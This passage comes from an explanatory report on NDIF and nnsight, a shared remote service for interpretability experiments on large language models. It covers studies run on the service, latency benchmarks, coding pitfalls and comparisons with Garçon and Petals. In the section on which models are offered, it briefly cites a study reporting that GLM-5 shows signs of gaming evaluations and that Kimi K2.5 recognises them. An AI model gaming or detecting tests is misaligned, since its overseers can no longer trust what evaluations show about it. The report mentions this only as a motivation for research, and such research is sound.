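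The code's setting for adapter strength also multiplies the MLP's own output, so setting it to zero removes the MLP as well as the adapter. Because the adapter runs alongside the whole MLP, users cannot merge it into one of the weight matrices afterwards, as people often do with LoRA. An adapter attached to a single matrix would avoid that problem.

### Studies of models with 70 billion parameters or more

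*NDIF*, a conference poster by the NDIF team, credits the platform with results on how models encode concepts across languages, process sentences and keep track of what people believe. The most detailed study to use the platform's largest model is about how models track beliefs.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model keeps one character's beliefs separate from another's. They wrote short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. On stories with no statement about who could see whom, Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 88%.

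In the most revealing experiment, the answer for the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The team prepared a second story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, where the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the final token from the second story into the original, one layer at a time, for 80 pairs of stories. In Llama 3 70B, copying after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as one would expect if the activations already contained the answer. Copying between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story.

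"Beer" wasn't the right answer to either question, so the copied activations can't have contained the answer itself. They seem to have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. The paper calls this a lookback.

The team ran the 70-billion-parameter model on two A100 GPUs of its own, with 160 gigabytes of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 405 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so they used NDIF to repeat the patching experiments on that model, again with 80 pairs each. They concluded that the larger model uses the same mechanism. They needed NDIF for this extension, at least with the hardware they had, but they made the original discovery on a model they could run themselves.

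They also left something out on the larger model. On Llama 3 70B, Prakash and colleagues had narrowed the effect down to a small part of each activation vector. Instead of copying the entire vector, they copied only its component in a chosen subspace:

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{other}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{original}}.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. Finding $P$ required collecting activations from 500 examples, extracting their main directions, and training a filter on 80 examples, in batches of four, to select the relevant directions. The experiment on Llama 3.1 405B skipped this step because of "computational constraints". nnsight can express such training, as the probe and LoRA programs show, so the obstacle was the compute required. The evidence for the larger model therefore shows which layers and tokens contain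 the information, but not which part of the vector contains it.

Three of the authors, including David Bau, also built NDIF, so the study is weak evidence of how easily outsiders can use the platform. A study by Csordás and colleagues at Stanford is a better test, although they too thank NDIF's engineers for their support. They asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation, and ran most of their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B through NDIF. Unless they needed a special dataset, they used ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions.

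They ran each problem normally and then again with one layer skipped, for each layer in turn. Let $\delta_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream in the normal run, and $\bar\delta_\ell$ what it adds when an earlier layer is missing. The effect of the missing layer on layer $\ell$ is then

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_\ell - \bar\delta_\ell \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta_\ell \rVert_2}.$$

An 80-layer model has 3,160 such pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and the researchers kept the largest effect for each pair across all tokens and problems. Layers in the first half strongly influenced what later layers did. Those in the second half had much less influence on one another, though they still mattered for the model's answer. When the team skipped a layer for the beginning of a text and measured the effect only on the tokens that followed, skipping layers in the second half made hardly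 any difference, apart from a few at the very top. Similarly, the words decoded with the logit lens started to converge on the final prediction around the middle of the model.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next word and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use. The model relied on the same range of layers even for harder problems, which they tested with 20 examples at each difficulty level of a maths dataset and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in another. The main experiment used a small sample of ten problems, but the researchers kept the largest effect they saw, so a single strong influence among the later layers would have shown up. This makes the low values more convincing.

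The platform was convenient for this study but not strictly necessary. A model of this size fits on two A100s, as the belief study shows, though not every university group has them. The Stanford team also used smaller models for part of the work. They trained a linear map from every layer of one model to every layer of another, to see whether a deep model repeats a shallow one's computation in smaller steps. They chose two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, because larger ones wouldn't fit in GPU memory. NDIF wouldn't have been an easy alternative, since each nnsight session works with a single model and comparing two would require moving activations between them.

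In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small European university could host such a platform. They installed NDIF's software on a server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, and opened it to 16 researchers from seven countries between May 12 and June 25, 2025. The platform received more than 700 requests on its busiest day. The participants used activation patching and the logit lens most, and also trained linear probes and traced circuits.

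The server offered a 70-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which occupied five of its eight GPUs. The participants used it occasionally but did most of their work on GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. Many research groups can run those two models on a single GPU, so for most of this work the platform was a convenience. The pilot is also weak evidence about which methods researchers want, because the organizers chose the 16 participants from 29 applicants partly by whether their experiments would run on the available hardware.

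*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) shows what similar work involves without a platform. In it, an independent researcher set out to repeat an experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic, who had steered Claude models with a vector for a concept and asked them whether they detected an injected thought. To pass, a model had to say yes, name the concept, do so immediately and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

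The author rented a machine with eight H100 GPUs and steered Llama 3.1 405B with two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths. The model failed all 400 trials. It never reported an injected thought in 80 control trials without steering. At low strengths, the text was coherent but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths the model named the concept but produced nonsense. Trying other layers and a finer range of strengths didn't help.

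To afford the rental, the author used FP8, a format with one byte per weight, and acknowledges that this could have disturbed the activations enough to explain the failure. Using NDIF could have saved the rental cost but might not have settled this doubt, because Prakash and colleagues' runs on the same model also used one byte per weight, in the INT8 format.

### What the shared service permits

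In late 2024, researchers who wanted to run experiments on NDIF's copy of Llama 3.1 405B had to apply to a pilot programme by December 31, according to NDIF. This limit applied only to the service, since anyone with enough hardware could already have used nnsight on their own copy of the model without applying to NDIF.

Some restrictions come from the way a service loads a model. Prakash and colleagues examined the weight matrices of Llama 3 70B to find out which attention heads read from the directions they had identified. This calculation needs the weights, but it produces only one number per head, 5,120 in total, so a server could do it and return the result. nnsight lets users read a copy of the parameters for calculations like this. In the European pilot, though, reading parameters sometimes crashed a model that was spread over several GPUs. This is a software fault that another host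 or a later version may not have.

Participants in the pilot also asked for a way to switch between models during a session, which would make it easier to run comparisons like the one between the two Qwen models. Several wanted ready-made remote functions for common tasks such as the logit lens. The NDIF team's nnterp library, which standardizes interpretability methods across different kinds of models, meets part of that need.

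### Retraining the whole model

The design doesn't rule out retraining all of a model's weights remotely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list weight updates and training loops among the things nnsight can express. The obstacle is the amount of memory required. A common training set-up needs 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimizer uses. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 1,130 gigabytes, slightly more than all the GPU memory in NDIF's largest machine, even before counting activations. The researcher would also need a private copy of the model, since changes to the shared weights would affect everyone else's experiments. Services built for training are better suited to this work.

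Smaller changes to the weights are often possible without touching them. Suppose a researcher wants to edit a stored fact by adding a simple correction $uv^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$. For any input $x$,

$$(W + uv^\top)\,x = Wx + u\,(v^\top x),$$

so adding $u(v^\top x)$ to the matrix's output gives the same result as editing the matrix. The researcher has to include this intervention in every request, but it applies only to their own experiment.

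### Studying how a model learned

A finished model doesn't contain a record of its training, so a researcher who wants to know when an ability appeared needs checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. If the developer never released any, as with Llama 3.1, even full access to the final model can't recover them. The researcher can only train another model and hope that it develops similarly.

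If checkpoints are public, as they are for EleutherAI's Pythia models, the obstacle is storing and loading them. A hundred checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model would take up about 14 terabytes, and the host would have to load them one after another. A service designed to keep a few popular models ready for many users is poorly suited to this. However, each checkpoint is an ordinary model, so an experiment written for the final version should need little change.

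### Training sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope many of these directions correspond to recognizable concepts. Learning the dictionary takes an enormous number of activation vectors. A billion of them from a single layer of Llama 3.1 70B would fill about 16 terabytes, which is impractical to download.

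The server could train the autoencoder while it runs the model and discard the activations as it goes, as it does with a probe. Running a billion tokens through the model would occupy eight H200 GPUs for about half a day, assuming each performs 400 trillion operations a second. A funded project could pay for that, but on a free service other users would have to wait. Software is also an obstacle. Several applicants to the European pilot wanted to train sparse autoencoders, but Heithoff and colleagues report that the platform had no integrated support for this kind of training.

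Using an autoencoder that someone has already trained is much easier. To test one concept, a researcher needs only its direction, a vector of 8,192 numbers, and can steer with that. Finding which of the autoencoder's directions are active in a text requires the whole encoder on the server. For 65,536 directions, the encoder has about 537 million weights, which take up about a gigabyte at two bytes each.

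### Changing number formats and low-level code

The host decides how precisely to store the weights. A researcher can imitate a coarser format by rounding activations during a run, but can't restore detail that the host discarded when it loaded the model. To find out whether FP8 caused the introspection experiment to fail, somebody would have to load a second, more precise copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which would take up twice as much memory. The obstacles are cost and the host's possible reluctance to offer both versions.

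Even with its `.source` feature, nnsight can reach only values that are visible to Python. Fast GPU programs often combine several operations and never store the values in between. For example, some versions of the attention step don't keep the full table of how strongly each token attends to every other, so an intervention can't read it. The host can usually load the model with a slower version that keeps the table, but a user of a shared copy can't make that change alone. Users also can't test their own GPU programs without the host, because doing so would replace part of the code that everyone is using.

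The practical way to get control over number formats and low-level code is to run a private copy of the platform, which is possible because NDIF's code is public. Researchers then have to host the model themselves again. Heithoff and colleagues tried this on a computing cluster at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg that has AMD GPUs instead of NVIDIA ones. Most of the model code worked after small changes, such as replacing NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs with AMD's. The cluster's rules caused more trouble. They didn't allow Docker, the packaging system that NDIF relies on, so the team had to rebuild the core services with another tool. They also limited how long each job could run, which makes it hard to keep a model loaded.

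## What does remote work cost in time and effort?

A shared service spares researchers the work of hosting a model, but each request has to travel to the server, and perhaps wait in a queue, before the results come back. NDIF's builders have published timings for these delays. Researchers also have to write code for a machine they can't watch, and evidence about the effort this takes comes mostly from the software's own documentation and from a small group of users in Europe.

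### Loading once or paying a little on every run

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a single batch of 32 examples from a standard test. The test uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The team either ran everything on a local machine with four H100 GPUs or used nnsight to send the job to an NDIF server that had already loaded the model. They tested Llama 3.1 and OPT, an older family of open-weight models from Meta that comes in many sizes. Times below are in seconds, and the last column is calculated from the others.

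| Model | Local set-up | Local run | Remote set-up | Remote run | Break-even runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11 |
| OPT-13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 16 |
| OPT-30B | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 29 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 27 |
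| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | 114 |

Local set-up takes longer for larger models because all the weights have to reach the GPUs. Remote set-up always takes less than a second, since the laptop prepares only the placeholder version of the model. Each remote run, however, takes longer than a local one. If $S$ is the set-up time and $R$ the time per run, the two totals are equal after

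$$n = \frac{S_{\text{local}} - S_{\text{remote}}}{R_{\text{remote}} - R_{\text{local}}}$$

runs. For Llama 3.1 70B, that is (43.617 − 0.695) / (2.369 − 1.992), or about 114. A researcher who plans fewer runs than that finishes sooner on NDIF, and one who plans more finishes sooner on the local machine.

The break-even numbers are imprecise because each depends on a small difference between two noisy measurements. For Llama 3.1 70B, the paper gives an error of 0.12 seconds for the remote run and 0.06 seconds for the local one. With these errors combined, the difference is 0.38 ± 0.13 seconds, so the break-even point is between about 85 and 174 runs. The same calculation for OPT-66B gives 23 to 34 runs.

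The paper's text says that remote execution improves running time for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but in its table the remote run is slower at every size. NDIF saves time only when loading time is included. By that measure, a single run is already faster remotely at 1.3 billion parameters, taking 1.04 seconds compared with 1.31. A threshold near 3 billion would fit a researcher who loads the model and makes about four runs, but the paper doesn't describe such a case.

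The two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and OPT-66B, are almost the same size, but Llama's break-even point is four times as high because it took nearly twice as long to load locally and lost less time on each remote run. Loading time depends heavily on the disk. At two bytes per weight, Llama's loading time implies that the machine read about 3.2 gigabytes a second. On a shared university disk that read only 0.5 gigabytes a second, loading would take nearly five minutes and the break-even point would rise to about 750 runs.

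In practice these differences are small. The break-even point comes after about 75 seconds for OPT-66B and four and a half minutes for Llama 3.1 70B. Patching every layer and position of a ten-token prompt on the Llama model takes 800 runs. With 32 examples per run, they would take about 32 minutes remotely and 27 locally. Bundling the runs into sessions should remove most of the difference.

The comparison also assumes that the researcher already has four idle H100s, so it leaves out the price of the machine and the time a university cluster may take to allocate one. Two H200s, which are enough to hold Llama 3.1 70B, cost $9.60 an hour at the price Spheron quoted in November 2026. For someone who has neither the GPUs nor the money to rent them, an extra 0.4 seconds per batch is well worth accepting.

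### Fewer requests and smaller downloads

nnsight itself causes little of the delay. On the local machine, patching Llama 3.1 8B took 0.335 seconds with nnsight and between 0.332 and 0.352 with three other libraries, TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit. The only large difference was in loading: TransformerLens needed about 21 seconds where nnsight needed 6, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format.

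According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents (April 2026 version), opening a trace adds a fixed overhead of about 0.3 milliseconds. Reading or changing a value adds 0.03 to 0.2 milliseconds. In the NDIF benchmark, a remote run took roughly 300 to 850 milliseconds longer than a local one. Reading twelve layers in twelve separate requests would therefore add between 3.5 and 10 seconds, while a single request for all twelve would add less than one. The guide recommends combining traces for local work too, but this saves far more time on remote runs.

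Downloads can take much longer than any of this. A patching experiment can return a single score per example, so the benchmark is a poor guide to experiments that send back activations. Suppose a researcher saves the residual stream after all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B for 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each. At two bytes per number, this comes to 26 gigabytes, which takes 35 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Downloading one layer would take 26 seconds, and downloading only each prompt's last token at that layer would take just over one second.

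Heithoff and colleagues report that some participants in the European pilot waited up to 30 minutes for activations to download, and that participants asked for compressed outputs. Until a platform offers those, the best remedy is to do the calculation on the server, as in the Louvre experiment, which returns one token instead of 3 million scores.

### What happens when many people use it at once?

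The timings in the table don't include waiting for other users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the effect of other users separately, with Llama 3.1 8B on one 48-gigabyte GPU. They simulated between 1 and 100 users, each running as a separate process. Every request contained the word "hello" repeated up to 24 times and saved the output of one randomly chosen layer. They recorded response times over a 30-second window for each number of users.

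The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and the times also became more variable. This is what one would expect from a server that finishes one job before starting the next. If $N$ jobs of length $s$ arrive together, the first finishes after $s$ and the last after $Ns$, so the median is

$$\frac{(N+1)\,s}{2}.$$

If 20 users each ran a job that occupied the GPUs for two seconds, about as long as the patching batch on Llama 3.1 70B, the median wait would be 21 seconds and the longest would be 40 seconds.

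Requests will probably vary more in real use than they did in the test. All the simulated requests were tiny, whereas someone using a research service may submit a training loop. A session of 150 passes at two seconds each would hold up everyone behind it for five minutes. The linear increase in waiting time is therefore reassuring about the software, which kept working with 100 users, but it doesn't reliably predict how long a given user will wait.

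The team's plan to combine several users' requests into one forward pass would help most with small jobs like those in the test. NDIF now describes its users as sharing loaded models simultaneously, for tasks as short as a fraction of a second. This could mean that it combines their requests into one pass or that users just take quick turns. Researchers also don't have to wait while a job is queued. With `blocking=False`, nnsight submits the job, returns an ID and lets the program continue, so they can collect the results later.

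### Newer speed tests

The NDIF timings come from an early version, and the most detailed newer figures are for nnsight running locally on vLLM, a program for serving models. vLLM gets much of its speed by continually combining tokens from different requests into the same forward pass. *vLLM-Lens*, a post from April 2026, introduced a plugin for studying internals with vLLM and compared it with nnsight 0.6.3. The plugin's code is on the UK government's GitHub account.

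In the test, OPT-30B answered 1,000 prompts while each tool saved every token's activations at one layer. The plugin was 10.6 times as fast as nnsight with vLLM and 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's ordinary Transformers library. So nnsight took about 30% longer than Transformers, despite running on the fast vLLM engine.

The plugin's developers attribute most of the gap to problems that the nnsight team was already fixing. When they tried the unreleased fix, nnsight matched their tool on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. They also acknowledge tuning their own tool on the cluster where they ran the comparison. nnsight 0.8.4, released seven months later, still supports vLLM, so the test is worth repeating before choosing between the tools now.

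This test didn't involve NDIF or a network, so it doesn't update the break-even figures. But it suggests that in experiments that generate a lot of text, a tenfold difference in speed between engines matters far more than half a second of communication. On a remote service, the host chooses the engine.

### Mistakes that produce no error message

Code for nnsight looks like ordinary Python but follows extra rules, so writing it takes some care. The simplest rule is that nnsight discards anything the researcher hasn't marked with `.save()`. Forgetting this wastes a few seconds on a small local model, but in a remote session that spends five minutes training a probe, it means waiting in the queue again and repeating the whole session.

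A subtler version of the problem occurs only remotely. Suppose a researcher creates a list before the block and fills it inside:

```python
scores = []
with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    scores.append(lm.output.logits[0, -1].max().save())

print(scores)    # []
```

In a local run, the list and the code that fills it are in the same program, so this should work. Remotely, the server fills its own copy, and the list on the laptop stays empty even though the code calls `.save()`. The researcher has to create and save the list inside the block:

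```python
import nnsight

with lm.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    scores = nnsight.save([])
    scores.append(lm.output.logits[0, -1].max())
```

Another mistake can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that an intervention had no effect. To compare a layer before and after an edit, a researcher might save its output, set the activations to zero and save the output again. But saving keeps a reference to the activations, not a copy, so both saved values contain the edited numbers and their difference is zero. Calling `.clone()` before the edit avoids this by making a real copy.

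Loops over generated tokens can also hide a failure, because nnsight only issues a warning when it skips the lines after an open-ended `tracer.iter[:]`. Using a variable that one of those lines should have created usually raises an error. But in a notebook, the variable may still hold a value from an earlier run, so the researcher may unknowingly analyze old results. Looping over a fixed range prevents this. If the number of tokens isn't known in advance, a separate `invoke` block without a prompt also works.

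Reading layers in the wrong order is less dangerous because it normally stops the experiment with an `OutOfOrderError`. Gradients must be read in reverse order, since the backward pass starts at the end of the model. For example, code that uses gradients from layers 5 and 10 has to read layer 10's first.

Copying values between prompts in separate `invoke` blocks requires an extra command, called a barrier. In the Louvre experiment, both prompts go through layer 5 together, and the second block uses a value that the first has only just received. The barrier makes the second block wait until that value exists. Without it, the program stops with a `NameError`.

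Even the documentation is inconsistent about these details. One section of the guide for coding agents recommends replacing a layer's activations by assigning a new tensor to `output[0]`, but the guide's list of common mistakes calls the same operation wrong because some layers return a tuple.

### Finding a bug on someone else's machine

nnsight displays each stage of a remote job on the researcher's laptop: received, queued, dispatched, running and completed. If the code contains a `print` statement, the server sends the printed text back as a log message, so the researcher can check the shape or average of an activation without saving it.

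Errors used to be hard to trace because the code that fails isn't running where the researcher wrote it. nnsight's error reports now point to the line in the researcher's file. They also keep the type of error, so a program can respond to a missing layer differently from a failed calculation. A debug setting shows nnsight's internal steps when the short report isn't enough.

Some tools are easier to use locally. In a local trace, `breakpoint()` pauses the program so the researcher can inspect values interactively. A shared server could hardly allow this, since a paused job would hold up everyone else. The `scan` command is a partial substitute. It runs the experiment on fake tensors and catches mistakes such as asking for neuron 1,000 in a layer with 768.

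The developers of vLLM-Lens found nnsight hard to debug and blamed its "intervention graph approach", although the version they tested no longer used a recorded graph. Their complaint may instead be about deferred execution, which the old and new designs share. The researcher's code runs later, in another thread, and possibly on another computer.

NDIF suggests developing an experiment on a small local model and then running the same code on a large remote one. This takes a new user little effort and avoids most remote debugging, but it works smoothly only if the two models have the same structure and the software hasn't changed in the meantime.

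### Code that stops working

nnsight changes quickly. It went from version 0.5.15 in January 2026 to 0.8.4 in November, and many published examples no longer match the current release. The paper's program for attribution patching, for instance, requests each gradient before starting the backward pass. Since the 0.5 series, that request has to go inside a special `backward()` block. The same series made several of nnsight's own commands for lists, conditions and loops obsolete, because ordinary Python now does their job.

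Smaller changes can also break a working set-up. NNsight's January 2026 release notes list the removal of a setting for encrypted connections. Users instead put the full web address in another setting. Fixing this takes a minute once a researcher finds the cause, but someone returning to a project after six months may face several such changes at once.

Other changes come from the libraries that nnsight builds on. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library made the layers of Llama and Qwen models return plain tensors instead of tuples, and that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The bugs come from the same `output[0]` indexing that causes problems in older nnsight programs.

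Researchers working on their own machines can guard against software changes by recording the exact version of every library and keeping it fixed, but on a shared service the host decides when to update the server. After an update, researchers can quickly check that older code still does the same thing by repeating a small experiment with a known answer, such as the Louvre patch.

NDIF now also publishes instructions that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can load to write code for the current release. This should reduce the effort of learning the syntax. Researchers still have to check all code, including an agent's, for mistakes that produce plausible but wrong numbers.

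### One set of names for many models

Dumas's library, nnterp, deals with the differences between models. Hugging Face lets each developer choose the names of a model's parts, so GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h` and Llama's at `model.layers`. An experiment written for one fails on the other. nnterp gives the parts the same names in every supported model and always returns a layer's activations as a plain tensor. With it, the central part of the Louvre experiment should look like this:

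```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

lm = StandardizedTransformer("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with lm.trace(prompts):
    hidden = lm.layers_output[5]
    hidden[1, -7, :] = hidden[0, -7, :]
    best = lm.lm_head.output[-1, -1].argmax().save()
```

The researcher could run the same lines on GPT-2 by changing the model name, but would still have to check the token positions and choose a suitable layer. TransformerLens also offers uniform names, but it rewrites each type of model from scratch, which takes work for each new type and can introduce small numerical differences. nnterp instead uses the original Hugging Face code.

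When nnterp loads a model, it tests that each part returns data of the right shape, that attention probabilities add up to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers respects the order of the text. These tests caught the Transformers 4.54 problem on the day of the update. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

The library also has ready-made functions for the logit lens, steering and patchscopes (a method that moves activations from one prompt into another). Another function tracks the probability of chosen answers. It counts a word's first token both with and without a leading space. Language models treat these as different tokens, which researchers easily overlook.

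nnterp has gaps that matter for NDIF's users. The list of tested models in the 2025 paper includes Llama and gpt-oss but not the architecture of DeepSeek R1, the largest model on NDIF's list. Users can add a model by specifying how its parts correspond to the standard names. Reading attention probabilities requires a slower version of the attention step and relies on variable names inside the Hugging Face code, so a new release can break it.

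In November 2025, Dumas was still exploring how nnterp could run experiments on NDIF. By April 2026, nnterp was on NDIF's GitHub page, and *NDIF*, the team's 2026 conference poster, presents it as one of three core tools alongside nnsight and Workbench. The automatic tests may be harder to move to the platform, because a laptop that holds only placeholders for the weights can check shapes, but checking whether an intervention changes the output requires running the real model.

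### Experiments without code

Workbench is a website where people can run experiments on NDIF's models without installing software or writing code. NDIF opened it as a public beta in October 2025 and advertised it as a way to look inside a model with 405 billion parameters. Because users don't write the program, they can't read layers in the wrong order or forget to save a value.

Northeastern University uses Workbench in a course on the internals of neural networks. In one exercise, students reproduce a published result with Workbench's logit lens. Students also get alternative explanations for a result, such as the way the software splits words into tokens, and are asked to design an experiment to distinguish each one from the main hypothesis. Causal interventions come later in the course.

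The logit lens shows what a model seems to be predicting at a middle layer, and running it in a browser is a quick way to find an interesting case. Testing an explanation of that case usually takes an intervention or a control suited to the question, and researchers will often need nnsight for that. Participants in the European pilot gave tools with little or no code the highest possible score for helping beginners and people from other fields, but some worried that hiding the details could make results harder to interpret and reproduce.

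### Which models, and for whom?

Researchers can see which models NDIF currently offers on its status page or with the nnsight command `nnsight.ndif_status()`. A second command checks a single model but may report that an available model isn't running. The first user of a model that NDIF marks as "warm", such as Llama 3.1 405B, may have to wait for it to load. At the loading speed in the benchmark, that would take a little over four minutes.

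The age of the models is a bigger limitation than the wait. The vLLM-Lens post cites a 2026 study by Read and colleagues that found signs that GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) games evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) recognizes them. The study didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models. Researchers who want to investigate it need recent models of that size. Unless NDIF agrees to load one on demand, they have to find other hardware.

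NDIF also excludes researchers who have neither a US affiliation nor a US collaborator. A French doctoral student could qualify through a co-author in Boston, but without one would have to run nnsight on other hardware. Users create an account through CILogin, which lets them sign in with their own institution's account.

The rule also affects people who build software for the platform. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation for an independent library that trains probes, warns that NDIF is only for users based in the United States, a stricter limit than NDIF's own rule. The page also notes that the library's remote functions haven't been fully tested, so a user with access may be the first to find a problem.

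### What users of the European pilot reported

The eDIF pilot at Ansbach offered similar access to researchers with a European affiliation. Its organizers gave the 16 participants tutorial notebooks, including a step-by-step introduction and two worked examples, one about gender bias in a model's answers. The organizers asked participants for feedback halfway through and at the end.

Participants gave an average of 4.2 out of 5 for the introduction and ease of use, and 4.0 for how intuitive the system was. About half estimated that the platform had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30% to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Five-sixths had used the platform for part of their research, and everyone who answered wanted to keep access. Many preferred nnsight to TransformerLens, mainly because nnsight could run experiments remotely.

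These numbers probably represent very few people. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that relatively few participants gave feedback, and the percentages fit a group of six, split three, two and one for the time savings and five out of six for use in research. Twelve respondents would also fit some of the figures, but that would be a high response rate for 16 participants. The time savings are the participants' own estimates, not the result of a timed comparison. The organizers had also chosen people who needed more computing power, so the ratings show that the platform can satisfy suitable users but not how well it would serve most researchers.

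The complaints are more useful, because even one user can find a real fault. Besides slow downloads, participants reported models that froze and jobs that stopped partway. Errors became more common as the number of requests rose towards the end. Participants asked the platform to handle dropped connections and retry failed jobs automatically. They also wanted recent small models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, and information about how much GPU memory a job used. Another request was for single commands to run routine sequences, such as extracting activations, selecting the strongest ones and training a probe on them.

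Hosting the platform also took effort. The organizers could follow NDIF's official installation guide, and the server needed little besides GPUs, but they had to find out by trial and error how many GPUs each model required. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2 small, which needs about half a gigabyte even at four bytes per weight, occupied a 48-gigabyte one. The 8-billion-parameter model took two more and the 70-billion-parameter model the remaining five, so the server was full with three models. When a model froze, the organizers got no alert and had to check the monitoring screens to find out.

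## How do other systems give access to a hosted model's internals?

NDIF keeps the weights on its own machines and runs researchers' code there. Its users share one loaded copy of each model and download only the values they save. Other systems differ on at least one of these points, and the differences affect which experiments are practical, how fast they run and who has to trust whom.

### Garçon: sending code to a colleague's server

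Anthropic built the closest forerunner of NDIF for its own staff. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool, about 1,000 lines of code for studying models too large for one computer. The usual method, a notebook with PyTorch hooks, no longer worked for models of that size.

With Garçon, a researcher started a server by giving it a name and the location of a model. The model had named "probe points", such as the neuron activations in the MLP of layer 4. The researcher wrote a Python function, attached it to one of these points and ran a prompt. When the model reached the point, the server passed the activations to the function, which could save them or return altered ones for the model to use instead. Garçon also gave access to gradients and weights.

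The function was sent to the server using cloudpickle, a library that packs up Python objects, including code. Each GPU ran one process. The first process received the request and passed it to the others. All of them ran it in step, and then the first collected the results. NDIF's shards later worked in much the same way.

Because the code ran beside the model, researchers could reduce the data before sending it. For example, Anthropic's team wanted to find the tokens that most strongly activated each MLP neuron across potentially millions of texts. A function at each layer kept a running list of the ten highest activations per neuron and discarded the rest. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 MLP neurons each, so sending all their activations for a million tokens would mean transferring about 4.6 terabytes. Ten values per neuron, each with a four-byte record of where it occurred, total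 about 138 megabytes.

Accounts differ on whether people could share a Garçon server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that sharing was unsafe because Garçon ran arbitrary code, so each user had to start a separate copy of the model. But Elhage and colleagues write that several users could share a server, which stored each connection's data separately. They also kept servers running with commonly used models so that nobody had to wait for a model to load.

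Both accounts can be right if "unsafe" means unsafe when strangers share the server. The 2021 description includes nothing that would have stopped one user's function from reading another user's data or crashing the server. That hardly mattered among colleagues who could download the weights from the company's storage anyway, but a public service can't rely on that kind of trust.

NDIF also differed more from Garçon in 2024, before nnsight began sending the user's own code to NDIF's servers, as Garçon did with its own. Safe sharing on NDIF now depends on how well those servers confine that code.

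### Petals: sending activations to the researcher

In Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), the researcher's code stays on the researcher's machine. The model is spread over volunteers' computers, each holding several consecutive layers. The researcher's program looks up each token's list of numbers, finds a chain of volunteers who together hold every layer, and sends the numbers along it. When the last layer's activations come back, the program turns them into scores for the next token. For BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, the researcher's machine needs at least 12 gigabytes of ordinary memory but no GPU.

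To edit an activation, the researcher has the volunteers run the model up to a chosen layer and return the activations. The researcher then changes them with ordinary PyTorch code and sends them to the next layer. In the Louvre experiment, volunteers would run the first six layers, the researcher's laptop would copy one list of 4,096 numbers over another, and volunteers would run the remaining 26 layers.

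Petals volunteers run only the model's own layers. According to the package page, hosting a server doesn't let other people run custom code on it. Users therefore can't interfere with one another's experiments, which makes sharing simple. When Borzunov and colleagues had eight users generate text at once on a simulated network of 12 servers, each user's speed dropped by only about 20%.

During training, the volunteers' servers calculate gradients for the activations and send them back, but they never change the weights they hold. The researcher's machine stores and updates the adapter or other trained parameters, so several people can train different things on the same servers.

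The drawback is that researchers can't easily reach the activations inside a layer, only those between layers. Switching on three MLP neurons, as in the experiment that makes Llama 3.1 8B answer "lie", would mean changing a calculation inside a layer that a volunteer is running. Since the weights are public, a researcher could in principle download that one layer, run it locally and leave the others to the volunteers. A layer of BLOOM has about 2.5 billion weights, or 2.5 gigabytes at one byte each, which many laptops could hold.

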